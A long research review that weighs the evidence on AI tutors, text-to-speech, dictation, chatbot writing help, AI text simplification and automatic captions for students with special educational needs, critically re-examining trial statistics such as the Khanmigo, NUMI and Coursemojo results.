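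These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions. Students leave when their scores improve, so excluding them would have removed many of those the program had helped most. But including them dilutes the average, because they no longer use Khanmigo in the sessions. To estimate the effect of a full year in the program, Oreopoulos and Low divided the second-year effect of 0.084 SD by 0.61, the average share of the year that students spent in the sessions, and got about 0.14 SD.

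The figure of 0.14 SD assumes that students stop benefiting once they leave the sessions, and it is too high if they keep some benefit. It also comes from the better of the two years, and the difference between the years could be due to chance. The same calculation for both years together gives 0.089 SD.

Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gain mainly to the practice, not to the AI tutor. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour on the platform. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently, so practice alone could account for the whole effect. Among students with access to Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills made more progress on the test. Chatting more was not associated with more progress once the researchers controlled for skills.

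They still consider a gain of 0.14 SD good value. Intensive human tutoring produces 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per student, compared with about $15 for Khan Academy with Khanmigo. That is an argument for structured practice in remedial sessions, and it doesn't depend on AI.

In 2023 Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, predicted in a TED talk that AI would transform education. By April 2026 the organisation's leaders were calling Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students, according to a Chalkbeat article that Oreopoulos and Low cite.

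### Did Khanmigo help special education students?

Students with a special education designation made up 26.7% of the comparison group if each student counts once per term, or 22.5% if each counts only once. The two groups together included roughly 500 of these students. An appendix to the paper reports the effect on these students alone (the subgroup effect) and an interaction test, which checks whether a tool's effect differs between two groups of students.

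Students without the designation gained 0.038 SD per term from being in a Khanmigo grade, and students with it gained 0.040 SD. On the face of it, the program worked equally well for both.

However, the difference of 0.002 SD has a standard error of 0.029, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.055 to 0.059. At the lower end, special education students would have gained nothing or lost a little, and at the upper end they would have gained about two and a half times as much as everyone else. Oreopoulos and Low are right to conclude only that there is no large difference between the groups. Because the average effect is so small, the trial cannot detect even a difference that would matter a great deal to these students.

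This is still stronger evidence than any study in Park's pool provides. The researchers assigned the program at random, tested it in ordinary schools and included far more students with disabilities. They also registered the subgroup analysis before they had the results, although they labelled it exploratory.

The designation covers every kind of disability, so a benefit for students with ADHD could cancel out a loss for students with dyslexia. The researchers knew which students had dyslexia, about one in ten, but they do not report a separate effect for them. They also do not report what accommodations students had in the sessions or on the test. The results do not cover students whose disabilities prevent them from taking the MAP test, because students needed a score at both the start and the end of a term to be counted.

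The results may also depend on the choice of test. Khan Academy uses MAP scores to select each student's exercises, so its practice may prepare students particularly well for that test. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which Khan Academy does not use to select exercises.

### Why so few students asked for help

Khanmigo was always available during the sessions, and 96% of students sent it at least one message. But in the second year, for which the researchers had detailed records of 563 students, the typical student used it on only a third of practice days. Even in exercise sessions where they got something wrong, the typical student sent a message only 17% of the time.

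Most of the messages were short. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, such as a number with no working. Another 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts, 13% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% were off topic. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, so students rarely had the conversations that were supposed to make an AI tutor better than a worksheet. Khanmigo's questions invite bare answers, though, so such answers don't necessarily show laziness.

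To get help from this kind of tutor, a student has to notice a difficulty, put it into words, type it and read the reply. Khan Academy's leaders found that students in general struggled to formulate questions. Dyslexia, language disorders and ADHD can each make some of these steps harder, so special education students may well have used Khanmigo even less than their classmates. Oreopoulos and Low do not break usage down by special education status, so we cannot tell from their trial whether they did.

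In January 2026, Khan Academy changed its software so that the AI tutor's chat opened by itself soon after the page loaded, but researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low describe a separate experiment in US elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged children to use an AI reading platform. The children used it more, but their achievement did not improve.

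In a 2018 trial, researchers gave teachers smart glasses that showed, in real time, how each student was getting on with a computer tutor, so students did not have to ask for help. According to a review by Walker and colleagues, the glasses led teachers to give more attention to struggling students, and the gap between stronger and weaker students narrowed. The trial had 286 students and lasted only two lessons, but a similar system might suit students with SEN who rarely ask for help.

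### NUMI, a tutor that starts the conversation

A second trial in Hamilton County tested NUMI, a mathematics practice platform that a team at the University of Toronto built for research. When a student gives a wrong answer, NUMI's AI tutor steps in without being asked. It names the likely misunderstanding and goes through the solution one step at a time, with a question at each step. The trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), involved 6,997 students aged about 11 to 14 in 20 schools.

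Each student used NUMI for one lesson of about 50 minutes in March 2026. The software randomly assigned students to a version with the AI tutor or one without. Both versions had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, so any difference in results must come from the AI. The Khanmigo trial could not separate the effect of the AI from that of the practice. About half of the students, also chosen at random, had to get three answers in a row right before they could move on. Oreopoulos and colleagues call this the mastery rule and expected it to give students a reason to use the tutor's help.

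The tutor seemed to help during the lesson. Among students under the mastery rule, those with AI got the next question right after about 40% of their mistakes, compared with 32% for those without it. But students with AI took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer and completed fewer questions. Such delays could be worse for a student who already works slowly because of a disability, but the results on pace combine all students.

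A week later, 6,327 of the students took a four-question test without the tutor. Two of the questions covered what they had practised. On these two, students who had used the AI scored 0.044 of a question higher than those who had not under the mastery rule, and 0.041 lower without it. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The most encouraging result was on a single practised question, which 40.2% of students with AI answered correctly under the mastery rule, compared with 37.0% of those without. Walker and colleagues call this a significant gain, but the p-value in the August version of the paper is 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The overall results resemble those of the trial in Türkiye, where the chatbot that gave hints avoided harm but, as Oreopoulos and colleagues note, did not improve exam results over having no AI. Low use can't fully explain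 the weak results, because NUMI's tutor stepped in whether or not students asked.

The paper gives results by disability only for that one question and only for students under the mastery rule:

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a disability (525) | 34.8% | 35.3% | +0.4 points |
| Other students (2,387) | 38.0% | 41.7% | +3.8 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

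Chance could explain why the tutor appears in this table to help only students without disabilities and to double the gap from about three points to six. The interaction test has a p-value of 0.470, which means that if the tutor helped both groups equally, a difference at least this large would occur almost half the time. For the 525 students with a disability, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 9. An interval this wide is expected when the outcome is one question that each student got right or wrong.

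Concluding that the tutor works equally well for everyone would be just as mistaken. If anything, the NUMI figures are a reason for concern, and a longer trial with a longer test could show whether that concern is justified.

### Coursemojo's claim to have closed the gap

The strongest claim for students with disabilities comes from a study of Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing lessons. Students read a text from their normal curriculum and answer questions about it. The tool comments on each answer and asks follow-up questions. It can also read text aloud and take dictation. *Coursemojo Efficacy Study* (Schechter, Gulemetova and colleagues, 2025) compared six schools in one Tennessee district that used the tool with six in the same district that did not, over the 2024–25 school year.

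Schechter and her co-authors work for LXD Research, a firm that evaluates educational products. LXD's own review panel certified that the study met the federal standard for "moderate" evidence, and Coursemojo publishes the report on its website. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the certification was not independent.

The main result comes from the state English test scores of 2,045 sixth-graders. After statistical adjustment for differences between the students and schools, those in Coursemojo schools scored about 7.5 points (0.12 SD) higher than those in comparison schools. Special education students appeared to gain more. The 178 in Coursemojo schools scored 10.3 points (0.16 SD) higher than the 214 in comparison schools, a statistically significant difference.

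Schechter and colleagues then write that Coursemojo reduced the gap between students with disabilities and their "general education peers" from 16 points to 5. Most readers would take this to mean that special education students in Coursemojo schools scored only 5 points below their own classmates. That is almost certainly not what the researchers measured. Their chart sets both groups of special education students against a single line for all students in the comparison schools, and the arithmetic fits only that reading:

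| | Comparison schools | Coursemojo schools |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 335 | 342.5 |
| Special education students (worked out from the reported gaps) | about 319 | about 330 |
| Gap within the same schools | 16 | about 13 |

The 5-point gap is between special education students who had Coursemojo, who scored 330, and the average student who did not, who scored 335. Measured this way, the gap would also shrink from 16 points to 5 if a program raised every student's score by 11 points, even though special education students would still be just as far behind their classmates. Within the Coursemojo schools, the gap was about 13 points, which is 3 points, or about a fifth, narrower than in the comparison schools.

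Even those 3 points may be due to chance. The researchers report no interaction test for this claim, but their other figures allow a rough check. They mark the 10.3-point gain for special education students as significant at the 5% level and stronger results at the 1% level. This implies that the gain has a standard error of at least 4 points, which is larger than the extra 3 points. The study therefore gives no good reason to believe that Coursemojo helped special education students more than others.

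Coursemojo may still have helped these students as much as others, which would be worthwhile. But with only six schools in each group and no random assignment, a good principal or a strong team of English teachers in one or two schools could produce the same result. Students in the Coursemojo schools were also more often economically disadvantaged (40%, compared with 25% in the comparison schools), and their average reading score at the start of the year was 0.11 SD lower. The researchers adjusted for this, as the What Works Clearinghouse requires.

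The 184 students who used Coursemojo most often scored 9.5 points above the comparison group. The 526 medium users scored about the same as the comparison group, and the 213 lightest users scored 18 points below the heaviest users, or about 8.5 points below the comparison group. The average across all three groups is roughly zero, not 7.5, probably because these are raw scores. If so, students in the two sets of schools did about equally well on the state test, and Coursemojo's whole advantage comes from the statistical adjustment for where they started.

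Schechter and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these results that using Coursemojo at least 2.5 days a week "unlocks" its full benefit. Students who use a program often may also attend more regularly, finish their work faster or have better-organised teachers, and any of these would raise their scores without the program. A student whose disability makes the activities slow or tiring could be a light user for that reason alone.

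A second study of Coursemojo, with 2,771 students in 13 schools, also had mixed results. Walker and colleagues report that Coursemojo users scored 10.5 points higher on the Texas state reading test but did no better on MAP.

The claim about the gap has spread beyond the company's website. Evidence for ESSA's *Coursemojo (Mojo)*, an entry in an online guide that rates school programs by the evidence standards in US federal education law, gives Coursemojo a "moderate" rating. It also repeats the claim that students with disabilities narrowed the gap with general education peers by two-thirds. A special education director using the guide to choose a reading program will find that figure, but not the 13-point gap that remained in the schools that used Coursemojo.

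## Do text-to-speech, dictation and simplified text help?

Coursemojo can read a passage aloud and take dictation, but its evaluation did not test either feature separately. Other researchers have tested such features on their own, and the evidence is strongest for text-to-speech, which helps many but not all students with reading difficulties understand a passage. Researchers have studied dictation and chatbots much less. Simplified text helps some readers, but it can leave out the idea the student was supposed to learn.

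### Why listening can help, and when it fails

A student who decodes written words slowly and with effort may forget the start of a sentence before she reaches the end. If software reads the sentence aloud, she can concentrate on its meaning.

A common model of reading treats comprehension as the product of two abilities, decoding and understanding spoken language, each rated from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a student with dyslexia who rates 0.4 for decoding and 0.9 for language would reach 0.36 on her own and 0.9 if text-to-speech did all the decoding. A classmate who rates 0.9 for decoding and 0.4 for language would also start at 0.36 but reach only 0.4 with text-to-speech, because the classmate already decodes well. Such children are common enough that Spencer and Wagner (2018) could pool 86 studies of them in *The Comprehension Problems of Children With Poor Reading Comprehension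 Despite Adequate Decoding*.

Listening also creates problems. Readers slow down at a difficult sentence without thinking about it, but listeners have to pause the audio. A student with ADHD whose attention lapses for ten seconds loses her place, and finding it again is harder in a recording than on a page. A student who hears "solvent" pronounced correctly may still not know what it means. Tables and formulas are even harder to follow by ear. "One over x plus two" could mean 1/x + 2 or 1/(x + 2), and a table read out row by row becomes a string of numbers without their headings.

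### How much does text-to-speech improve comprehension?

The main meta-analysis is now eight years old. Wood, Moxley and colleagues (2018), in *Does Use of Text-to-Speech and Related Read-Aloud Tools Improve Reading Comprehension*, pooled 22 studies of students with reading disabilities and found an average effect of 0.35 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. This is plausible for a tool that removes one obstacle. But the average includes people reading aloud as well as software, and the software predates today's neural voices. It also reflects what students understood with the audio on, so it is evidence about access to a text, not reading skill. Newer syntheses have not produced a firmer figure because few of the available studies involve struggling readers.

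Banter Speech's *My child struggles to understand what she's reading* summarises two 2014 meta-analyses of tests read aloud to students. Scores rose for students with and without disabilities, and rose more in reading than in mathematics. The gain for students without disabilities suggests that reading aloud made the test easier for everyone, which weakens the case for treating it as an accommodation on a reading test.

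Recent studies disagree about who benefits. In *Impact of text-to-speech features on the reading comprehension of children*, Keelor, Creaghead and colleagues (2023) gave 8- to 12-year-olds with reading and language difficulties five passages under different conditions, including silent reading, listening only, and text-to-speech with and without highlighted words. Text-to-speech improved comprehension, most of all for children with dyslexia alone. This fits the model above, since these children can understand the words once they hear them. It remained unclear whether highlighting helped.

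Researchers in Taiwan found nearly the reverse. In *The effects of text-to-speech on reading comprehension in junior high school students* (2026), they tracked students' eye movements during silent reading and with text-to-speech. Students who had ADHD and reading difficulties understood more with the audio. Students with dyslexia understood no more, although they finished sooner and with less effort. Typical readers gained nothing, and the audio disrupted their normal reading. The Taiwanese students were older than Keelor's and presumably read Chinese, whose characters do not spell out sounds as an alphabet does. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. A school can test whether text-to-speech helps a particular student by giving her two similar passages, one with audio and one without, and asking the same kinds of questions about each.

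Studies of branded apps are often weaker. In *An Exploration into Dyslexic EFL Learners' Reading Comprehension through AI Tools*, 16 adults learning English as a foreign language used Speechify, a text-to-speech app, in a 12-session workshop. The researchers used a dyslexia checklist to select participants, then interviewed them about comprehension, anxiety and motivation. Interviews can show whether people like an app and why, but not whether they understand more with it. The participants were also adults reading a foreign language, and unknown words may hinder such readers as much as decoding does.

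### Eight weeks of listening and dictating in Sweden

In the Swedish study *Effects of assistive technology for students with reading and writing disabilities*, Svensson, Nordström and colleagues (2019) examined what happens to students' own reading if they spend their support time on assistive technology instead of reading practice. They recruited 149 students from 60 schools, most of them in grade 4 and the rest in grade 8 or the first year of high school. All had decoding scores at or below the 10th percentile. One group had 24 one-to-one sessions of 30 to 40 minutes over eight weeks, in which they listened to texts on a tablet and then typed or dictated what they had understood. They received no other remedial teaching during those weeks. The comparison group had their usual special education, which often included practice in decoding.

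The two groups' gains did not differ significantly on any reading test, straight after the sessions or at the one-year follow-up, although Svensson and colleagues had expected the comparison group to improve more in decoding. On a timed test of word reading, fourth-graders who had used the technology went from 73.7 words at the start to 95.3 a year later, and those in the comparison group went from 79.1 to 100.9.

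Svensson and colleagues' conclusion that the technology had "a remedial value" is stronger than the evidence supports. Every group received support, so the study can't show how much the students would have improved through ordinary lessons alone. It also didn't show that the two methods work equally well. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD either way on most of the fourth-grade tests, so the students who listened could have fallen behind by an amount that matters.

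The only significant difference in grade 4 was in listening comprehension, where the comparison group gained 0.37 SD more over the year than the students using the technology. This is odd, because the students using the technology had practised listening, and with a dozen tests the result may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the technology.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers compared possible ways of splitting the students and chose the one that gave the groups the most similar average decoding scores, rather than assigning students at random. This balances decoding scores but not necessarily motivation or help at home. By the one-year follow-up, 45 of the 149 students had left the study, although their starting scores were similar to those of the students who stayed.

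After the eight weeks, some students in the technology group also read one text and listened to another. The 25 fourth-graders took an average of 156 seconds to read and 74 to listen. They answered 3.1 questions correctly after reading and 2.7 after listening, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Svensson and colleagues describe the scores as almost the same, but listening may have slightly reduced these students' understanding while it halved the time they needed.

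Audio saves time only for students who read more slowly than the voice speaks. The nine older Swedish students who took the same test saved ten seconds. In *The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension*, 18 secondary students with dyslexia spent longer on a text when it came with audio. On an assignment with open-ended questions, their reading time rose from 2.2 to 3.1 minutes and their scores stayed the same.

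A year after the sessions, 55% of the Swedish students who answered a questionnaire were still using the apps, and the weakest readers used them most. Those who disliked the apps mentioned garbled scans, dictation errors and embarrassment at being the only one in class with a tablet.

### Dictation

A student writing by hand or keyboard has to decide what to say, spell it, and form or find the letters, all at once. Dysgraphia and dyslexia make the spelling and letters so demanding that little attention is left for the content, and a motor impairment can make writing physically tiring. Dictation software handles the spelling and letters, but the student has to compose whole sentences aloud, often in a room full of classmates, and then check what the software wrote.

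Correcting dictation errors can cancel out the time saved. Suppose a student dictates 200 words in two minutes and needs 20 seconds to find and fix each mistake. At a word error rate of 5%, she has ten mistakes and finishes in a little over five minutes. At 15%, she has thirty mistakes and needs twelve minutes, whereas typing the text at 20 words a minute would take ten. Error rates are often higher for students whose disability affects their speech, including some with motor impairments.

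The mistakes are also hard for these students to see. A spellchecker won't flag Maya's "salute" for "solute", because both are real words. She might catch it if text-to-speech reads her account back, but she won't hear that the software wrote "their" for "there", because the two sound the same.

Researchers can judge a dictated text by its length, its errors and its quality, and one can improve without the others. Students who talk more easily than they write may produce longer texts that ramble. Spelling errors will fall whether or not the student has learned to spell, because the software does the spelling. The fairest way to test quality is for teachers to mark typed copies of dictated and ordinary texts without knowing which are which.

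Svensson and colleagues planned to measure how well students could express themselves with dictation, but concede that none of their tests captured this. They relied instead on a questionnaire, in which 73% of students and 59% of parents felt that the student could communicate in writing as well as classmates. In a separate paper, Nordström, Nilsson and colleagues report that some students did not benefit from text-to-speech and dictation even after extensive training, and recommend fitting the tools more closely to each student. Stockholm University's *Assistive technology for students with severe writing difficulties*, which describes a project with children aged 10 to 12, calls research on technology for producing text "limited", in contrast to research on listening.

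Some newer studies use single-case designs, which suit a tool whose effect varies widely between students. *Speech-to-text intervention to support text production among students with writing difficulties* (Baeck, Mossige and colleagues, 2024) used this design in the Nordic countries. Linnaeus University in Sweden has planned another single-case study of listening and dictation for pupils aged 10 to 15 in special schools.

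### Chatbots as writing support

A chatbot can do far more of the work than dictation software. It can ask a student what happened in the experiment, suggest an order for her points, correct her spelling, rewrite her sentences or write the whole account. If Maya's chatbot corrects only her spelling, the science in the account is still hers, and the help works as an accommodation. If it explains why the salt dissolved faster, her teacher is marking the chatbot's explanation. In a spelling test, even spelling correction would replace the skill the teacher is testing.

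Psychologists use the term "offloading" for handing mental work to a tool. Offloading spelling may allow a student with dysgraphia to think about her argument. The danger is that she offloads the argument too, and she has more reason to do so than her classmates because writing takes her more effort.

Much of what researchers know about disabled people's use of chatbots comes from their own reports. *We do use it, but not how hearing people think* (2024) surveyed deaf and hard-of-hearing people about tools such as ChatGPT, which participants used to get past communication barriers with hearing people. Help with written English may be very valuable to someone whose first language is a sign language. But a survey cannot show whether the chatbot improved the writing, or whether the person writes better or worse after they stop using it. The two ChatGPT studies in Park's pool, described earlier,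 do not answer these questions because one measured reading comprehension and the other English conversation.

People's opinions of a chatbot can be a poor guide to what they have learned. Kreijkes and colleagues studied 405 students who used a language model or took notes while reading. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* that the students liked how the model reduced complexity. But Donna Roper, an assessment specialist commenting on Shanahan's *AI and Reading Comprehension* (2026), says that students who used the chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes. Similarly, in the trial in Türkiye, students did better in practice with an ordinary chatbot and then did worse without it.

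Neither account gives separate results for students with SEN. These students might lose more than their classmates because they offload more, or they might lose less because they take notes by hand so slowly that they miss the content anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare the unaided writing test results of students with SEN who had written with a chatbot for some months with those of similar students who had not.

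### How simplification loses an idea

A language model that shortens and rewords a passage tends to drop whatever seems secondary. Here is an invented sentence from Maya's worksheet, with one idea in italics:

Table salt dissolves faster in hot water because the water particles hit the crystals more often, although heating barely changes how much salt the water can hold.

A model might turn it into this:

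> Salt dissolves faster in hot water. This is because the tiny bits of water hit the salt more often.

The simplified version is easier to read and contains no false statement, but it leaves out the idea in italics, so it no longer explains the difference between how fast salt dissolves and how much can dissolve. If asked whether hot water can hold a lot more salt than cold water, Maya would probably say yes, incorrectly. The simplified version also drops the word "particles", which will appear in her test.

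Guidroz and colleagues at Google built a system meant to prevent such losses. One Gemini model simplifies the text. Another breaks the original into single claims and looks for each in the new version, then checks the new version for claims that are not in the original. It should find three claims in the salt sentence and flag one as missing. The system gives each error a weight, such as 2 for a missing claim or 4 for an added falsehood like "hot water can hold far more salt". A third model rates how easy the text is to read. The system then rewrote its own instructions over 824 rounds to produce easier texts with fewer errors.

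A simplified text that keeps every idea can be longer than the original. Adding "But hot water does not hold much more salt than cold water" would restore the missing claim and bring the simple version to 31 words, three more than the original. The three sample passages that Guidroz and colleagues print also grew longer, because the model explained technical terms instead of deleting them. Readability formulas based on word and sentence length would rate both simple versions of the salt sentence as easy, even though one leaves out an idea.

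### Who understands more after simplification?

Guidroz and colleagues tested their system on 4,563 adults from the general population. They randomly assigned people to read original texts, simplified ones or both, then asked them multiple-choice questions. Readers of the originals answered 44.3% correctly and readers of the simplified texts 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points. The gain was 14.6 points for medical research articles and between 3 and 6 for law, finance and technology. Simplification also made readers more confident, even in subjects where their answers hardly improved, so a student saying that a simplified text "makes sense now" is not good evidence that she has understood it. The trial excluded children, and the paper does not give separate results for people with disabilities.

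Studies of readers with disabilities are far smaller. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) gave 12 German texts to 18 adults with intellectual disabilities and 18 without. Each person read some texts in the original, some simplified by professionals and some simplified by software. Participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of questions about the texts correctly overall, compared with about 25% expected from guessing, and the software's versions helped them only a little. They rated those versions as slightly easier than the originals. Participants without disabilities found them no easier, and possibly harder.

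Even that result makes the software look better than it was, because the researchers left 9 of the 48 questions out of the comparison. The software had deleted the information needed to answer them, and students in a classroom would still face such questions. Säuberli and colleagues used a model older than ChatGPT and expected newer ones to do better, but professional simplification also had less effect on the participants with disabilities than on the others. Some of them skimmed or skipped the texts, a problem that shorter sentences may not solve.

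*An Investigation of the Impact of Using Artificial Intelligence to Adapt Grade-level Text* (Redmon, 2026) is much closer to school practice. Sixteen middle and high school students with intellectual and developmental disabilities read science and social studies passages, then wrote down what they remembered. AI-adapted passages significantly improved recall for the 11 stronger readers (p = 0.016). Redmon found no significant effect for the five weakest, who were barely beginning to read, but with so few students she could have detected only a very large effect. These students may also have been unable to read even the adapted text and needed to hear it, or they may have understood more than they could write. Once Redmon had set up her prompts, adapting a passage and producing matching questions took under four minutes, which a teacher could manage before a lesson.

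In Madjidi and Crick's dyslexia study, 14 undergraduates read AI-reworked passages faster. This is a benefit only if they understood as much, since a passage with fewer ideas also takes less time to read. Researchers at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia built an AI reading platform for people with dyslexia that offers simplified text among other features. Lagonsin (2026), in *Swinburne AI reading tool boosts support for dyslexia*, reports that users' comprehension and confidence improved, but that no single feature helped everyone.

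Research with deaf readers has often examined what they want from such tools. Participants in *Design and Evaluation of an Automatic Text Simplification Prototype with Deaf and Hard-of-hearing Readers* wanted to read without interruption and to choose what the software changed. In *Bridging Literacy with AI*, Lee, Na and colleagues tested the usability of a Korean digital textbook with simplified passages for deaf students. Comprehension is hard to measure because a reader who understood a passage can still answer wrongly if the question is complicated. Alonzo, Trussell and colleagues (2021) therefore tried simply worded questions, reading speed and readers' own ratings as measures with deaf and hard-of-hearing adults at different levels of literacy.

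Many deaf students who sign read the school's language as a second language, so a result from hearing second-language readers is relevant to them. Murphy Odo (2025), in *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, found that neither AI nor human simplification made a passage easier to understand once he accounted for how familiar readers were with its topic. Explaining the topic for a few minutes beforehand might help such readers more than shorter sentences would.

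### Does the tool replace practice that the student needs?

Timothy Shanahan, a US reading researcher, argues that simplified texts take away the work through which children learn to read. He asked ChatGPT to rewrite a page of *Little House on the Prairie* for younger readers. A sentence about a family leaving their house "lonely and empty in the clearing among the big trees" became "They drove away and never came back." Children cannot learn to interpret "lonely and empty" from a text that doesn't contain those words. He also argues that children make more progress with texts they cannot yet read comfortably, and he compares having AI simplify a text to paying someone else to do your exercise.

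Svensson and colleagues studied fourth-graders who had already had at least three years of ordinary and special teaching. After another year, both groups in the study were still at least 1.5 SD below the norm for their age in word reading. Students like these will miss most of school science if they have to read fluently before they can study it. Svensson and colleagues compare text-to-speech to glasses, which children are given without first waiting for their eyesight to improve.

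Part of this dispute comes from comparing lessons with different purposes. Shanahan is writing about lessons that teach reading, while Maya's worksheet is meant to teach her about salt. But students also get much of their reading practice in science and history, so a student who listens in every subject may lose practice that her reading lessons don't replace. Researchers can find out whether this harms students' reading only by testing them without the tool.

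Unaided tests so far give little support to the fear in the case of text-to-speech. In *Effects of text-to-speech software use on the reading proficiency of high school struggling readers*, an experiment with 164 ninth-graders in Hawaii, one group used the software for course reading for a little under an hour a week over ten weeks. They then did better than the comparison group on unaided tests of vocabulary and comprehension. The Swedish students gave up their usual remedial teaching for eight weeks without detectable loss in decoding. An earlier Swedish pilot by Lindeblad, Nilsson and colleagues (2017) also found reading gains among 35 students aged 10 to 12, but had no comparison group.

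These results come from brief use by older children. The Hawaiian students used the software for about ten hours in total, and the Swedish sessions added up to about thirteen. A student who listens for an hour every school day will pass both totals within three weeks. All the students had also had several years of reading instruction. Svensson and colleagues say that children need basic decoding skills first, and recommend intensive reading teaching for at least the first three years of school. The evidence therefore supports giving a ten-year-old with severe dyslexia an audio version of her science book, but not replacing a six-year-old's reading lessons with audiobooks.

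Shanahan's objection to simplified text is harder to assess. The simplification studies above tested how well people understood the passages they were given, not whether months of reading simplified text made them better or worse at reading ordinary texts. Audio carries less of this risk because students still hear the author's original vocabulary and sentences.

Neither Swedish study followed students for more than a year, but a child who starts listening to her textbooks at eight may do so for another ten years. How well she can read at eighteen, and how much science and history she has learned by then, matter most to her. To measure these, researchers would need to follow such children through school and test them regularly, both with the tool and without it.

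## How accurate are captions and speech recognition for the students who need them?

Automatic captions are generated from sound, so their accuracy depends on who is speaking, how clearly and in what room. The best systems now get about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud. But Zoom's automatic captions got 36% wrong in real online Spanish lessons, and speech recognition software not adapted to children got 58% wrong with three- and four-year-olds. Researchers have often measured these kinds of errors but have rarely tested what students learn from automatic captions.

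### From sound to captions

Older speech recognition systems used three models in turn. One matched the audio to speech sounds, one matched the sounds to letters, and one worked out which words were likely to follow each other. Current systems do all three jobs with a single neural network, as *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) explains. The best get 5% to 12% of words wrong in spontaneous speech, compared with 20% to 30% for the leading systems in 2005.

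Live captions are harder to produce than a transcript made afterwards, because later words are often needed to identify earlier ones. If a chemistry teacher says "a weak acid", the software may show "a week" and correct it only when it hears "acid". It can wait for more words before showing anything, but then the captions fall behind the experiment. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared nine dictation set-ups and found that the most accurate were the slowest. The one with the fewest errors in quiet English speech (5.5%) waited until the speaker had stopped, then typically took almost two more seconds. It also produced text for every recording that contained no speech.

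The word error rate, introduced earlier, counts wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and added words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a biology teacher says, "Plants do not take in oxygen during this light reaction." If the captions omit "not", that one deletion in ten words gives a word error rate of 10%. Substituting "the" for "this" gives the same rate. With the first error, a deaf student reads the opposite of what the teacher said, while the second does no harm.

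The error rate can also exceed 100%. In an example from *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, by Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, a child said "firetruck" and the software transcribed it as "why do not you wear", which counts as five errors for one spoken word.

### Measures that weigh the harm

Many deaf readers pick out the key words in a caption, so errors in those words harm their understanding more. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (2017) introduced a measure called ACE, which estimates this harm for each error. Its successor, ACE2, uses a language model to estimate how important the affected word was and how far the wrong word is from it in meaning. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) describes another measure, which weights different kinds of error by how serious caption users rated them.

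Regulators in the UK and Canada have adopted a fourth measure, NER, in which trained people grade each error by its severity and also check punctuation and speaker labels. A score of 98 out of 100 counts as good. In the original formula, even the most serious kind of error, which gives the reader false but believable information, lowers the score only as much as one lost word. A 5,000-word lecture could contain 100 such errors and still score 98.

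Rey (2026), in *The Role of Automatic Speech Recognition Live Captions*, used the NER measure of caption accuracy to score live automatic captions in two in-person undergraduate classes. The captions reached the pass mark of 98%, but with more serious errors than earlier studies had found. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a deaf student could follow the lesson.

Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, compared three of these measures (word error rate, ACE2 and NER) with ratings from 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, who judged captions on clips from live television. For the broadcasters' own captions, most of which people probably produced, all three measures matched the ratings fairly well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match). For automatic captions the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.39, with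 ACE2 the lowest. The automatic captions varied less in word error rate and ACE2 score, which by itself lowers a correlation and may explain part of the drop for those two measures. It cannot explain the drop for NER, on which they varied slightly more. A school choosing caption software should still ask the students who will read the captions, whatever score the supplier quotes.

### Captions in real lessons

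*Beyond Aggregate WER* (Kellert, Harish and colleagues, 2026) tested captions on seven online Spanish sessions for English-speaking university students. Zoom got 29% of the instructors' words and 54% of the learners' words wrong. The best system, a commercial service from Meta, got 13% of the instructors' words and 23% of the learners' wrong. Beginners who switch between two languages are unusually hard to transcribe, so captions should be more accurate in an English-language science lesson. But a deaf student in any class needs to follow classmates as well as the teacher, and a single average can hide a high error rate for classmates' speech.

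*Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) found that in ordinary classrooms Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, got 16% of teachers' words wrong in English. For a teacher who speaks 130 words a minute, that is about 21 caption errors a minute. The test used a 2022 version of Whisper, and newer software would probably do better. But in *SimClass* (2025), a model adapted to classroom speech still got roughly 20% to 32% of words wrong.

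Noise can matter more than the choice of software. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports an error rate of about 15% for both teachers and children in preschool classrooms where each wore a microphone. In separate recordings of young children's everyday surroundings, the rate was 17% when speech was much louder than the background and 62% when the background was louder. A microphone on the teacher's collar is therefore likely to help, but it does little to improve recognition of a classmate answering from the back row.

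Technical terms are hard for speech recognisers because they are rare in training recordings. All four recognisers in *MUSCAT* (2026) performed poorly on the scientific vocabulary in discussions of research papers. Giving the software a list of terms is an easy, partial remedy. The developers of *Stan* (2026), an assistant for a university thermodynamics course, did this with terms such as "fugacity" before the software transcribed the lectures, and it recognised them much better. Maya's science teacher could do the same with "solute" and "solvent" if the caption program accepts a word list.

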